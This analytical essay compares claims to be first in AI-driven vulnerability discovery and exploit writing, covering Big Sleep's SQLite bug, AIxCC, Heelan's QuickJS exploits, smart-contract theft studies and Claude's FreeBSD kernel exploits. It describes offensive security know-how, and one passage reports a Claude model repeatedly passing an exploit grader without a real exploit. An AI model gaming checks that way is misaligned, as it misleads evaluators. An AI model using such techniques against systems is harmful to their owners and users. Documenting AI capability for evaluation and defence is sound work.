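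Protect AI presented its discoveries as the first unknown flaws found by an autonomous AI. As stated, this was wrong, because Team Atlanta had announced its SQLite flaw in August. It is less clear whether Protect AI's were the first AI-found flaws that let attackers run code remotely. Protect AI published first, but ZeroPath lists such a flaw dated 22 July. Protect AI would need to show an earlier date to have been first to discover one as well.

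Many of the flaws the companies found were ones a careful reviewer would catch. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* (5 November 2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier imagined a future in which software makers use AI to remove every easily findable flaw before release, but added that "we're not even remotely there yet". Progress since then has been fast. In April 2026 the developers of FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD, published eight security notices. AI had helped to find the flaws in six of them, according to Fort in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws, found three of the six, and a researcher at Anthropic found the other three with Claude.

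### Google's fuzzers and OpenSSL

OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, helped to fix more than 11,000 flaws in eight years. People used to write its "fuzz targets", the small programs that connect each piece of code to the fuzzer. In August 2023 the OSS-Fuzz team announced that a language model could draft a fuzz target and correct its compilation errors. By November 2024 the model could also test the target, fix obvious mistakes and sort through the crashes that the fuzzer produced.

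On 20 November 2024 Google announced that fuzz targets written or improved by AI had revealed 26 unknown flaws. All were in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of internet traffic. Google estimated that the flaw was about two decades old.

The flaw, CVE-2024-9143, let a program read or write outside its own block of memory. Writing there can crash the program and might let an attacker run code. But this could happen only if the program accepted unusual encryption settings from an untrusted source, and the common protocols don't allow those settings. OpenSSL (2024) rated the flaw as low severity and didn't issue an urgent release.

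Google's team argued that no existing fuzz target written by a human could have found the OpenSSL flaw. That is probably true, but a human might have found it by writing a new target for the same code. Another of the 26 flaws is better evidence of what the model added. It was in cJSON, a program for reading a common data format. A human had already written a target for the same function, but only the model's target revealed the flaw.

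There were public signs of AI's role before the announcement in November. Google reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 16 September. OpenSSL published its notice on 16 October and credited "Google OSS-Fuzz-Gen", the tool that has models write fuzz targets. On 21 October a member of the team credited language models in a post on X, which the security company Intruder reproduces. When Google reported the flaw in September, the KernelGPT team had already been finding flaws in Linux in a similar way for months. Google claimed only that the OpenSSL flaw was "one of the first" that language models had discovered in critical software.

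### The order of the discoveries

The dates of discovery in the table are the earliest that the evidence supports, and some depend on the finder's own account.

| Work | Model's part | Found | Public | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues (TitanFuzz) | Writes test programs | By December 2022 | December 2022 | Bugs, security effect unclear |
| Meng and colleagues (ChatAFL) | Supplies message rules | After 10 May 2023 | By February 2024 | Established |
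| Yang and colleagues (KernelGPT) | Describes system calls | From 2023 | End of 2023 | Established |
| Fang and colleagues | Attacks websites | Already public | June 2024 | Not reached |
| Ortega | Examines code | February to April 2024 | June or August 2024 | Human role unclear |
| Team Atlanta | Part of a larger system | By 6 August 2024 | August 2024 | Extended |
| Karger (ZeroPath) | Examines code | From 21 July 2024 | 29 October 2024 | Human role unclear |
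| Dark Reading (Vulnhuntr) | Examines code | No date given | October 2024 | Extended |
| Google (OSS-Fuzz) | Writes fuzz targets | By 16 September 2024 | 16 October 2024 | Confirmed |

ChatAFL and KernelGPT can share the credit for the first previously unknown vulnerabilities found with a language model's help, because either could have found its flaws first. KernelGPT's first version came out about two months before the conference where Meng and colleagues presented ChatAFL. But Meng and colleagues had submitted their paper before the conference, and developers had already fixed three of the flaws by then.

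If Ortega's own account is right, he has the earliest date for a model finding a flaw itself. If only his August post counts, Team Atlanta was at least 11 days earlier, because on 6 August SQLite's maintainer fixed the flaw the team had found. Ortega's flaw was potentially more serious and, as far as his post shows, involved no fuzzer. Team Atlanta's flaw has a firmer date, and the system that found it had to search without human help.

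## Google's SQLite discovery and its claim to be first

On 1 November 2024, three days after ZeroPath published its list, Google's Big Sleep team announced that its AI agent had found an unknown flaw in SQLite. Google Project Zero wrote that it believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a "previously unknown exploitable memory ...". The claim covered only "widely used real-world software".

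A memory-safety issue is a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't access. Buffer overflows are the best-known kind. Several groups had already found previously unknown flaws with the help of language models, so Google's claim to be first depends heavily on its qualifiers.

### How the agent searched

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, the harness that had raised models' scores on practice challenges in June 2024. The team was still measuring its progress on small programs with known flaws, and SQLite was its first large experiment on real software.

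The team used variant analysis, which starts from a bug that developers have already fixed and looks for similar ones. Attackers often do this by hand and keep finding variants that fuzzing has missed. The team thought this task suited language models better than an open-ended search, because the agent starts with a concrete theory about what might be wrong.

People collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed trivial ones and those that affected only the documentation. For each remaining change, the agent got the developers' description, the lines that had changed, and a prompt to check the current code for related problems. It could browse the source code and run SQLite in a debugger, a tool that can pause a program at a chosen line.

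The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a large change to how SQLite handles the conditions in a query, which can limit the results to, for example, rows where the price is above 10. The agent guessed that SQLite had been mixing up some conditions and that the changed functions might still handle them wrongly. After reading more of the code, it tried to check this with a modified version of the developers' test.

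The test didn't work because it needed an extension that the team's copy of SQLite lacked. SQLite printed an error and exited without crashing. The agent worked out the cause from the error message. It still needed a "virtual table", whose contents SQLite gets from code instead of from storage, so it searched for built-in ones. It found several and picked generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers.

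A query on that table crashed the program, but in a different function from the one the agent had set out to test. The team remarked that the log reads a little like that of a human researcher, who starts with one idea and ends up with a slightly different bug. The agent had been vague about the bug it was trying to trigger, but after the crash it explained the cause much better. It then wrote a query aimed at that exact bug and produced a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

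### A column numbered minus one

In its final query, the agent requested only the row with ID 1 from a sequence of the numbers 1 to 10. SQLite passes each such condition to a function, along with the number of the column it applies to. In generate_series, the columns for the start, stop and step of the sequence are numbered 1, 2 and 3. The function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result, 0, 1 or 2, as a position in a short list in memory.

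But the row's ID has the special column number −1. The function didn't allow for this, so it calculated −1 − 1 = −2 and wrote two places before the start of the list. Each place takes up four bytes, so the write landed eight bytes too early, an error called a buffer underflow. In the team's tests, the write damaged half of a memory address that the function was about to use again. An attacker might be able to use that to take control of the program.

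The agent's copy of SQLite stopped before that point because the team had compiled it with assertions, which are checks that developers use in testing and usually leave out of released versions. One of these checks failed as soon as the position came out negative, and the error message showed which check had failed and in which function. This made the flaw much easier to notice and explain.

The agent got the cause right, apart from a harmless swap of the numbers of the stop and step columns. Its summary describes only the failed check, while the team's own text analyzes what would happen without the check. The model therefore found the mistake, but the published evidence that an attacker could exploit it comes from the human researchers.

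*SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow* (Glazunov, 2024), Project Zero's report of the bug, doesn't mention AI and credits only Sergei Glazunov, a member of the team. Outsiders must therefore judge what the AI did from the team's announcement, which includes excerpts from the agent's log. The bug report sets a 90-day deadline of 7 January 2025, which implies that Google reported the flaw on 9 October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

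Google published excerpts from one successful run but didn't say how many runs failed, how many code changes the agent examined or how many false alarms it raised. It also kept Big Sleep's design private. In May 2026 *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) still listed this as a difference between Big Sleep and AFuzz, a similar agent that uses commercial models and has a published design. AFuzz found a flaw closely related to one that Big Sleep had discovered in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. This is good evidence that the general method works for outsiders, but nobody outside Google can repeat the 2024 run.

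### Why fuzzers had missed it

A single short query triggers the flaw, but engineers had fuzzed SQLite for years without finding it. Google says they hadn't been fuzzing the right code. OSS-Fuzz tested SQLite without generate_series. Another fuzzing setup included it, but in an older version without the flaw. A third could have tested the same program as the agent, but few people seemed to use it.

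The team then tried to find the flaw with AFL, a fuzzer, following SQLite's instructions and making sure that the starting examples contained the words "generate_series" and "rowid", the name for a row's ID. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. The team also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the two words to the list of terms AFL could insert. It concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if one of its examples was already very close to the crashing query. AFL favours inputs that reach new code, but a query can run nearly all the same lines as the crashing query without triggering the mistake, so code coverage gives little guidance towards the flaw.

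This comparison is weaker than it sounds. A 32-core machine gets through 150 CPU-hours in less than five hours. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, because most of its random changes make the queries invalid. The team admitted this and thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. Some online commenters would have preferred a comparison with static analysers, which look for mistakes in code without running it. The experiment therefore shows that the agent found a flaw that existing fuzzing had missed, but not that agents are better than fuzzers at finding flaws.

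Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which specialises in unknown flaws, told IT Brew that the demonstration was "impressive" but that the bug was relatively simple to find. His main reservation was that the agent needed the full source code, which outsiders don't have for products such as Windows. That limitation matters less now because Anthropic's Mythos Preview worked from compiled Windows code in 2026, though with patches to guide it.

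### The claim, phrase by phrase

The word "public" in Google's claim fairly excludes secret discoveries, which outsiders couldn't check. But it also means Google's discovery should be dated to 1 November, when Google published it, rather than early October, when it found the flaw. The discoveries of Ortega, Team Atlanta, Protect AI, ZeroPath and Google's own OSS-Fuzz team were all public by 1 November, so the word doesn't exclude them.

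The term "AI agent" in Google's claim excludes projects that combined a model with a fuzzer, including ChatAFL, KernelGPT and the OSS-Fuzz team's work. In those projects, the model prepared the search and the fuzzer found the crash. The exclusion is fair because Big Sleep's agent showed a different ability. It identified a possible bug itself, tested for it, and changed its approach when the test failed.

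The boundary isn't sharp, though, because GPT-4 in KernelGPT also chose which code to read next and corrected its own errors, which made it an agent in a loose sense. The earlier work is still useful despite the exclusion. Yang and colleagues report that the Syzkaller fuzzer's developers requested some of KernelGPT's descriptions and added them to their own collection.

It is harder to say whether "AI agent" excludes Ortega's tool, because his post doesn't explain how it works. If the tool only gave the model one piece of code at a time and printed the response, it wasn't an agent.

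Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, included agents. Team member Hanqing Zhao told Georgia Tech that its SQLite discovery was "entirely autonomous". It is unclear whether a model or a conventional test found the flaw, but that is not enough reason to exclude the team.

"Previously unknown" fairly excludes the work of Fang and colleagues, whose "zero-day" flaws were already public. The flaw Google found was so new that Gemini's training data is very unlikely to have included it. But the model was very familiar with SQLite and often went straight to generate_series when it wrote a test. The team thought the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did.

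The word "exploitable" excludes Team Atlanta's flaw from Google's claim, and it is the most disputed qualifier. Team Atlanta's flaw was also a memory-safety issue. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the team's report on its system, lists an "off-by-one read" in SQLite among the team's zero-day bugs. But the flaw normally caused only a crash, and the distinction between crashes and exploitable flaws is old enough to be legitimate here.

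Some commenters objected that a crash is itself harmful, and that a common system for rating flaws counts loss of service alongside theft and tampering. Their objection is reasonable if "exploitable" covers any harmful effect, but Google used the word more narrowly, to mean that an attacker can take control. Google's evidence was incomplete even by that definition, because Glazunov called the flaw "likely exploitable", depending on how SQLite was compiled, and the announcement included no working exploit.

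Other commenters doubted that either flaw could be exploited in practice, because an attacker would first need to run database commands. The reply was that SQL injection lets attackers do that. This argument is stronger for Team Atlanta's flaw than for Google's, because SQLite by default enables generate_series only in its command-line program, not in the library that other software includes. An attacker who injected commands into a website would usually reach the library, so Google's flaw would seldom have helped.

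The term "memory-safety issue" excludes the discoveries of Protect AI and ZeroPath. Protect AI's tool examines Python programs, and Python manages memory automatically, so the flaws it finds are mostly of other kinds. Many of the flaws ZeroPath found were missing permission checks. The term is a fair description of what Google found, because memory safety is an established category, and IT Brew notes that CISA has urged developers to avoid such flaws. But it is little guide to how serious the excluded flaws were. The one that Protect AI found in RAGFlow let attackers run their own code on a server, which is worse than anything Google had shown for SQLite.

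"Widely used real-world software" excludes results on practice challenges, including Google's own earlier ones with Naptime. Linux, where KernelGPT found its bugs, and OpenSSL both qualify. OpenBSD has far fewer users than SQLite, but people run it on real machines, so it would be petty to exclude Ortega for that reason.

Google's discovery only partly fits this phrase. SQLite is widely used, but the flaw was in a version still in development. Commenters pointed out that Team Atlanta had found its flaw in a released version. Adding the word "released" to the claim would have excluded Google's discovery. Google's team was open about the version being unreleased and saw this as an advantage, because attackers never had a chance to use the flaw.

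The table applies each qualifier to Google and the earlier claimants. Where a group found several flaws, it refers to the most serious ones.

| Claimant | Public before 1 November 2024 | AI agent | Previously unknown | Exploitable | Memory safety | Widely used real software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (ChatAFL) | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues (KernelGPT) | Yes | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
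| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Varies |
| Ortega (OpenBSD) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Team Atlanta (SQLite) | Yes | Probably | Yes | Crash only | Yes | Yes |
| OpenSSL (flaw found by OSS-Fuzz) | Yes | No | Yes | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| Dark Reading (Vulnhuntr) | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes | No | Varies |
| Karger (ZeroPath) | Yes | Arguably | Yes | Yes | No | Varies |
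| Google Project Zero (Big Sleep) | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes, but unreleased version |

Every earlier claimant except Ortega clearly fails at least one test. Team Atlanta fails only on "exploitable".

### Ortega's objection and Google's side

Ortega objected within days. In an Infosecurity Magazine article of 4 November, which Kowatek reproduces, he said of Google that "they just needed to Google it" and called its claim "just an honest mistake". He said such mistakes are common among academics, who don't always know what happens outside their own circle.

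The criticism is reasonable. Ortega's August post replied to Wheeler's summary of the AIxCC semifinal. That summary also reported Team Atlanta's discovery of a SQLite flaw, which inspired Google's experiment. Anyone who looked up early reports of Team Atlanta's flaw could have found Ortega's post in the same discussion.

Ortega may well have been first, but his evidence is weaker than Google's because it consists mostly of his own account. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw Google reported, and Google published excerpts showing the agent's reasoning, its failed test and the crash, which give outsiders much more information for judging the AI's role.

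Google also acknowledged its closest rival. In the sentence right after its claim, it said Team Atlanta's discovery was why Google's team looked in SQLite for something more serious. Team Atlanta had the most to lose from Google's wording, but in Georgia Tech's article of 13 November, Zhao said the team was "thrilled" that its work had inspired research at Google.

### The OpenSSL flaw and the choice of date

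Ortega also pointed to the OpenSSL flaw that OSS-Fuzz had found with a fuzz target written by a model. Which discovery came first depends on which date is used, and Google had little reason to favour either because it made both.

| Event | OpenSSL flaw | SQLite flaw | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the developers | 16 September | 9 October | OpenSSL |
| Fixed | 16 October | 9 October | SQLite |
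| Flaw announced | 16 October | 1 November | OpenSSL |
| AI's role stated plainly | 21 October | 1 November | OpenSSL |
| Google's full account | 20 November | 1 November | SQLite |

OpenSSL's notice named Google's tool but didn't explain that it uses a language model, so the first plain statement is the post that Intruder reproduces. Someone who followed only Google's announcements would get the order of the OpenSSL and SQLite discoveries backwards. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) encourages this mistake by describing the OpenSSL flaw as "another real-world example" after the SQLite discovery, although Google had reported the OpenSSL flaw to the developers more than three weeks earlier.

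The OpenSSL flaw was reported before the SQLite one, so Big Sleep was not the first to find an unknown memory-safety flaw in widely used software with the help of a language model. KernelGPT and ChatAFL had done that even earlier. The OpenSSL discovery doesn't refute Big Sleep's narrower claim, because a fuzzer found the OpenSSL flaw, while an agent found the one in SQLite.

### Which "first" belongs to Big Sleep

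Google's claim is probably true as worded, if "exploitable" means "likely exploitable" and Ortega's tool doesn't count as an agent. If his tool does count and the flaw he found was exploitable, he was first. Big Sleep has a stronger claim to the first well-documented case, because no earlier claimant had published a comparable record of an agent suspecting a serious flaw, triggering a crash and then identifying the cause.

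Other AI systems had found unknown flaws in real software, including exploitable ones, before Big Sleep did. Team Atlanta had found an unknown memory-safety flaw, and Protect AI and ZeroPath had published exploitable flaws of other kinds. Big Sleep also did not show that an AI could write a working exploit for a flaw it had found.

Many news reports credited it with these broader firsts anyway. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* was among the careful ones, calling the discovery "possibly the first example" of an agent finding an exploitable memory-safety issue in real software. *Google's Big Sleep LLM Agent Discovers Exploitable Bug In SQLite*, posted by spatwei on the news site Slashdot, kept most of Google's description but dropped "public" and "we believe".

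Other accounts left out much more of the claim's qualifications. SiliconANGLE's headline, *Google’s Big Sleep AI model sets world first* (2024), presented the claim as fact, though the article called it "a claimed world first". ITPro opened by reporting a claim that no AI tool had ever found an unknown bug "in the wild", and only in the next sentence limited the claim to memory safety. Security researchers generally use "in the wild" for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, but this one had never reached a release.

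Flaherty shortened Google's claim in the title of *AI catches zero day vulnerabilities In real-world code for the first time*, although the article quotes Google's original sentence further down. KernelGPT had disproved the shortened claim about ten months earlier. Divinsky (2024), in *Google's AI tool Big Sleep finds zero-day vulnerability in SQLite database engine*, called the discovery the first public case of an AI system identifying a "critical" flaw. Google had not used that word, and its bug report described the flaw's impact as limited.

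Google's announcement may have contributed to the confusion because it made two different claims about a first. Just before the contested claim, the team introduced the flaw as the first real-world vulnerability that the Big Sleep agent had discovered. That statement covers only the team's own tool, but without the agent's name it becomes a claim about all AI. The survey *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) kept the narrower version and described the flaw as the first that Google's team had found through its own agent. Google again hedged with "We believe" in July 2025, when Joyce (2025) credited Big Sleep in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* with being the first AI agent to foil a planned attack directly.

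## Writing working exploits for newly found flaws

Big Sleep's agent stopped once it had crashed SQLite and explained the cause. From 2025, groups announced two stronger results: AI finding unknown flaws by the dozen or the hundred, and AI both finding an unknown flaw and writing a working exploit for it. These are separate advances, though news reports often treat them as one. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but nearly useless at exploiting them.

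For the exploit milestone, the flaw must have been unknown when the AI found it, and the exploit must give an attacker access they shouldn't have, such as administrator rights or the ability to run their own code. An exploit that only crashes the program doesn't count, although crashing a server can do real harm.

### From a crash to an exploit

Writing an exploit is harder than causing a crash because the attacker has to control how the program goes wrong. A program that writes outside its own block of memory will often overwrite something useless to the attacker and then stop. The attacker needs it to overwrite one particular thing with a chosen value and keep running.

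Modern systems defend against exploits by putting code and data at unpredictable addresses, preventing data from running as code, and confining risky programs to sandboxes. One flaw is rarely enough to get past all of these, so attackers often have to combine several flaws. A failed attempt may also crash the target and alert its owner, so a useful exploit has to work nearly every time.

Tests on known flaws show how large the gap is between triggering a flaw and fully exploiting it. David Brumley, whose software turned Microsoft patches into exploits in 2008, and Seunghyun Lee built ExploitBench from 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It divides exploitation into 16 abilities that a computer can check. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the tested models could trigger the flaws. With the standard harness, only Anthropic's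 Mythos Preview managed to run its own code in the whole V8 process, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model did this for two flaws, using a private harness. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

Some mistakes in a program's logic take almost no extra work to exploit once they are found. If a website doesn't check who is requesting a file, an attacker can exploit the flaw just by requesting the file. A model's success against a website is therefore weak evidence that it could take over an operating system.

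### Finding flaws in quantity

Any cutoff between "some flaws" and "many" is arbitrary. Fuzzers had already found 24 bugs in Linux using KernelGPT's descriptions, and 26 flaws in other projects using Google's AI-written fuzz targets. In 2025, models became much better at finding flaws by reading code.

On 22 May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan described one such find in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. To test OpenAI's o3 model, he gave it the 3,300 lines of code around that flaw, told it what type of mistake to look for, and ran it 100 times. It found the flaw in eight runs, reported nothing wrong in 66, and raised false alarms in the rest. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs out of 100, and the older Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

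Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines. Only one run in 100 found the known flaw, but the output of the other runs included a report of a similar flaw that he hadn't known about. In this second flaw, two connections to the server can share one user's record, and one can delete the record while the other is still using it. Heelan realised from the report that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate.

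The model had no tools and couldn't run the code, so it found this flaw by reading alone. Heelan chose the code and the type of mistake, and had to pick the real discovery out of roughly 50 times as much noise. He didn't publish an exploit. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw of that kind, which depends on the timing of several connections.

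Companies soon reported much larger numbers. In June 2025 XBOW announced that its system had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a site where companies pay for reports of flaws. The system had produced more than a thousand reports, which XBOW's staff checked before submitting them to comply with the site's rules on automated tools. The ranking depends on companies accepting the reports, which provides some outside confirmation, but it also rewards volume, and most of the details stay private. In August Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found and reproduced 20 flaws in open-source software. A human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

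The AIxCC final, also in August 2025, provides better evidence of autonomy because the systems had to work without human help. DARPA reports that they found 18 unplanted flaws, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs, and that every team found at least one. The teams also supplied 11 patches for real flaws. In one case, the program's maintainers had independently found and fixed the same flaw, which confirms that it was real.

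DARPA's best-known figure, that the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86% in a year, combines the results of all the teams. The seven finalists found 54 different flaws between them, so the best single system may have found far fewer. The two rounds also used different programs and planted flaws, so some of the rise could come from easier tasks. Some of the systems, including Team Atlanta's winning one, weren't pure language models.

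AISLE, the company that later found three FreeBSD flaws, reported all 12 of the flaws that OpenSSL published on 27 January 2026. Many specialists and fuzzers had already examined OpenSSL, so finding 12 new flaws there is more impressive than finding 12 in a little-used program. However, AISLE sells the system that found them, and OpenSSL's notices don't show how much AISLE's staff steered the search.

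A week later, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software, including the libraries Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic said the model needed no special tools, custom harness or specialised instructions. Fortune (2026) reported that the results came from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities.

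Which group was first to find many flaws depends on how many are required. The KernelGPT team and Google had found dozens by 2025, with the help of fuzzers. XBOW had submitted more than a thousand reports by June 2025. Of these groups, Anthropic was the first to claim to have found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source software, in February 2026. Such totals depend on how much a group spends on searching as well as on how good its model is.

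### The first exploits for flaws that AI had found

The earliest well-dated case of AI both finding and exploiting an unknown flaw involves smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. On 3 October 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) ran two agents, one based on GPT-5 and one on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two unknown flaws and wrote exploits that stole $3,694 on a simulated copy of the blockchain. In one contract, a function that should only have estimated a user's reward also paid it out.

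Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a theoretical profit of $218. The researchers never attacked the real blockchain. But four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a thief independently used it to take about $1,000, which is strong evidence that the agents' exploit would have worked.

Anthropic published the study in December 2025. It came out of research programmes at Anthropic and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The agents had up to an hour for each contract and no human help. But a smart contract is small, its code is public, and an exploit consists of ordinary transactions and doesn't involve corrupting memory. XBOW may also have been earlier. Bug bounty schemes often require reports to demonstrate the attack, so some of XBOW's reports from the first half of 2025 probably included working exploits for websites.

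Heelan did the same for more conventional software in January 2026. An agent he built on Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He then set up agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals. Heelan (2026) reports in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and a full-length run of Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50.

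Heelan's software graded the exploits automatically by checking whether they made QuickJS do something it normally can't, such as start another program. An agent can therefore keep trying until it succeeds or the money runs out, without a person judging each attempt. Heelan expects hacking groups will eventually be limited by how many tokens they can afford instead of how many hackers they employ.

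He published his code, a detailed account and the agents' raw output. heise online's *AI and Security* contrasted this favourably with reports whose claims readers must take on trust. The demonstration is limited by its target, QuickJS, which is much simpler than the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and has at most about a tenth as much code. The exploits also used gaps in its defences that human specialists already knew about.

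Heelan urged AI developers and government institutes to attack difficult, real software with large budgets and to publish the results, even if they got no exploits. Seven weeks later, Anthropic published results for Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, and the Frontier Red Team then had the model try to exploit them. In *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the team reports that the model succeeded with two, after hundreds of attempts at dozens of bugs, and that five other Claude models failed.

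Firefox is much more widely used than QuickJS, but the test conditions were easier in some ways. The model attacked only the JavaScript component, without some of the browser's defences, and its prompts contained hints about which code to examine. It also repeatedly passed the automatic grader without a real exploit, so the team had to improve the grader several times. The team called Opus 4.6 the first model it had observed writing a browser exploit "with minimal hand holding".

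### Two exploits for one FreeBSD flaw

The best-known claims to have been first concern CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's network file sharing. It let an attacker take complete control of an affected server over the internet. FreeBSD announced the flaw on 26 March 2026 and credited Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, "using Claude".

Three days later, the security company Calif gave Claude the announcement and told it to reproduce the flaw and write an exploit. Claude had a working exploit about eight hours later, and was active for about half that time. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) calls it the first remote kernel exploit, to the company's knowledge, "both discovered and exploited by an AI". The post appeared on 31 March, according to Calif's list of its research.

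Calif published all 44 of its prompts, so the human's part is unusually easy to judge. Claude wrote the code and solved most of the technical problems, including finding the causes of several crashes. But a person corrected the test setup, told Claude that FreeBSD lacked one common defence, suggested working in stages, and pointed it to an earlier exploit as an example. FreeBSD also lacked a second common defence in that part of the code. One reader commented on the post that people wrote this kind of exploit in the 1990s.

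Calif's exploit was a one-day exploit, because Claude started from the public announcement of the flaw. The company's claim is true only if "an AI" can mean two different models. Carlini had found the flaw with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not yet announced, and Calif used Opus 4.6 to write the exploit.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and reported that the model had exploited the same flaw itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model scanned hundreds of files for several hours and produced a complete exploit. They called this "fully autonomous", meaning that no human took part after the initial request.

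That description may be slightly too strong. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), a blog post very critical of Anthropic, summarises emails in which Carlini explained the work. He had written a harness to search Linux for flaws, which he adapted to FreeBSD and started. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then started a second harness to write the exploit. If the summary is accurate, a person chose the target and connected the two stages, while the model worked alone within each. This is still much less help than Calif gave.

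Calif's post also helps to date Anthropic's exploit. It mentions another exploit that someone had shared privately, which took six rounds of messages instead of Calif's 15 and used a different strategy. Anthropic's exploit also takes six rounds and uses the same strategy as the private one, so it is probably the exploit the post mentions. In that case, Mythos Preview had written it by 31 March, a week before Anthropic announced it.

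Calif may have had an even earlier case. Its *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (August 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had searched FreeBSD's code in March and produced 39 confirmed findings. Three of them became exploits that gave full control of a machine over the network. The earlier exploit that Calif showed Claude on 29 March was labelled "FBSD-001" and may be the first of these three. If so, when Calif made its claim about the other exploit, it already had a kernel exploit for a flaw that Claude had found. But Calif published the details more than four months later, and the March date comes from its own records.

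| Work | Found and exploited | Published | Target | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (smart contracts) | October 2025 | December 2025 | Simulated blockchain | Chose the contracts |
| Heelan | By January 2026 | January 2026 | QuickJS | Built separate agents for finding and exploiting |
| Ben Asher and colleagues | By March 2026 | 6 March 2026 | Part of Firefox, fewer defences | Gave hints |
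| Calif (public flaw) | Exploited 29 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | FreeBSD | 44 prompts |
| Carlini and colleagues | Found by 26 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | FreeBSD | Chose the target, started each stage |
| Calif (own search) | March 2026 | August 2026 | FreeBSD | Recorded in its prompts |

The smart-contract study is the best-documented first case for live software of any kind, though XBOW may have been earlier. Heelan's exploit is the earliest of these that required control of a program's memory, and the easiest for others to reproduce. Anthropic was the first to exploit a widely used program, if the stripped-down part of Firefox counts. It also published the first case in which the same model found a flaw in an operating system's kernel and used it to take over a machine across a network. Calif had published an exploit for that flaw a week earlier, written by an older model with some guidance.

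### Mythos Preview's discoveries

The FreeBSD flaw was one of thousands that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found in about a month. Each copy of the model worked in an isolated container with a program, its source code and a short prompt to find a vulnerability. To save money, Anthropic first had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies then examined different files, starting with the highest rated. Another copy discarded trivial bugs, and human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

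For example, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. The flaw depended on two mistakes. The first was a missing check that seemed harmless. The second could cause trouble only if a number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which seems impossible. But without the check, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around and both comparisons came out true.

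Anthropic found this flaw and several dozen others in OpenBSD in a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some reports and exploits to establish their dates. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. The later confirmation of more than 1,500 flaws is better evidence that the discoveries were real.

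The change in exploit writing was larger. When Anthropic repeated the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws used in the test, and Mozilla had already patched them, so the test measured only exploitation. According to flyingpenguin, the success rate in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview falls to 4.4% without the two flaws that contributed most.

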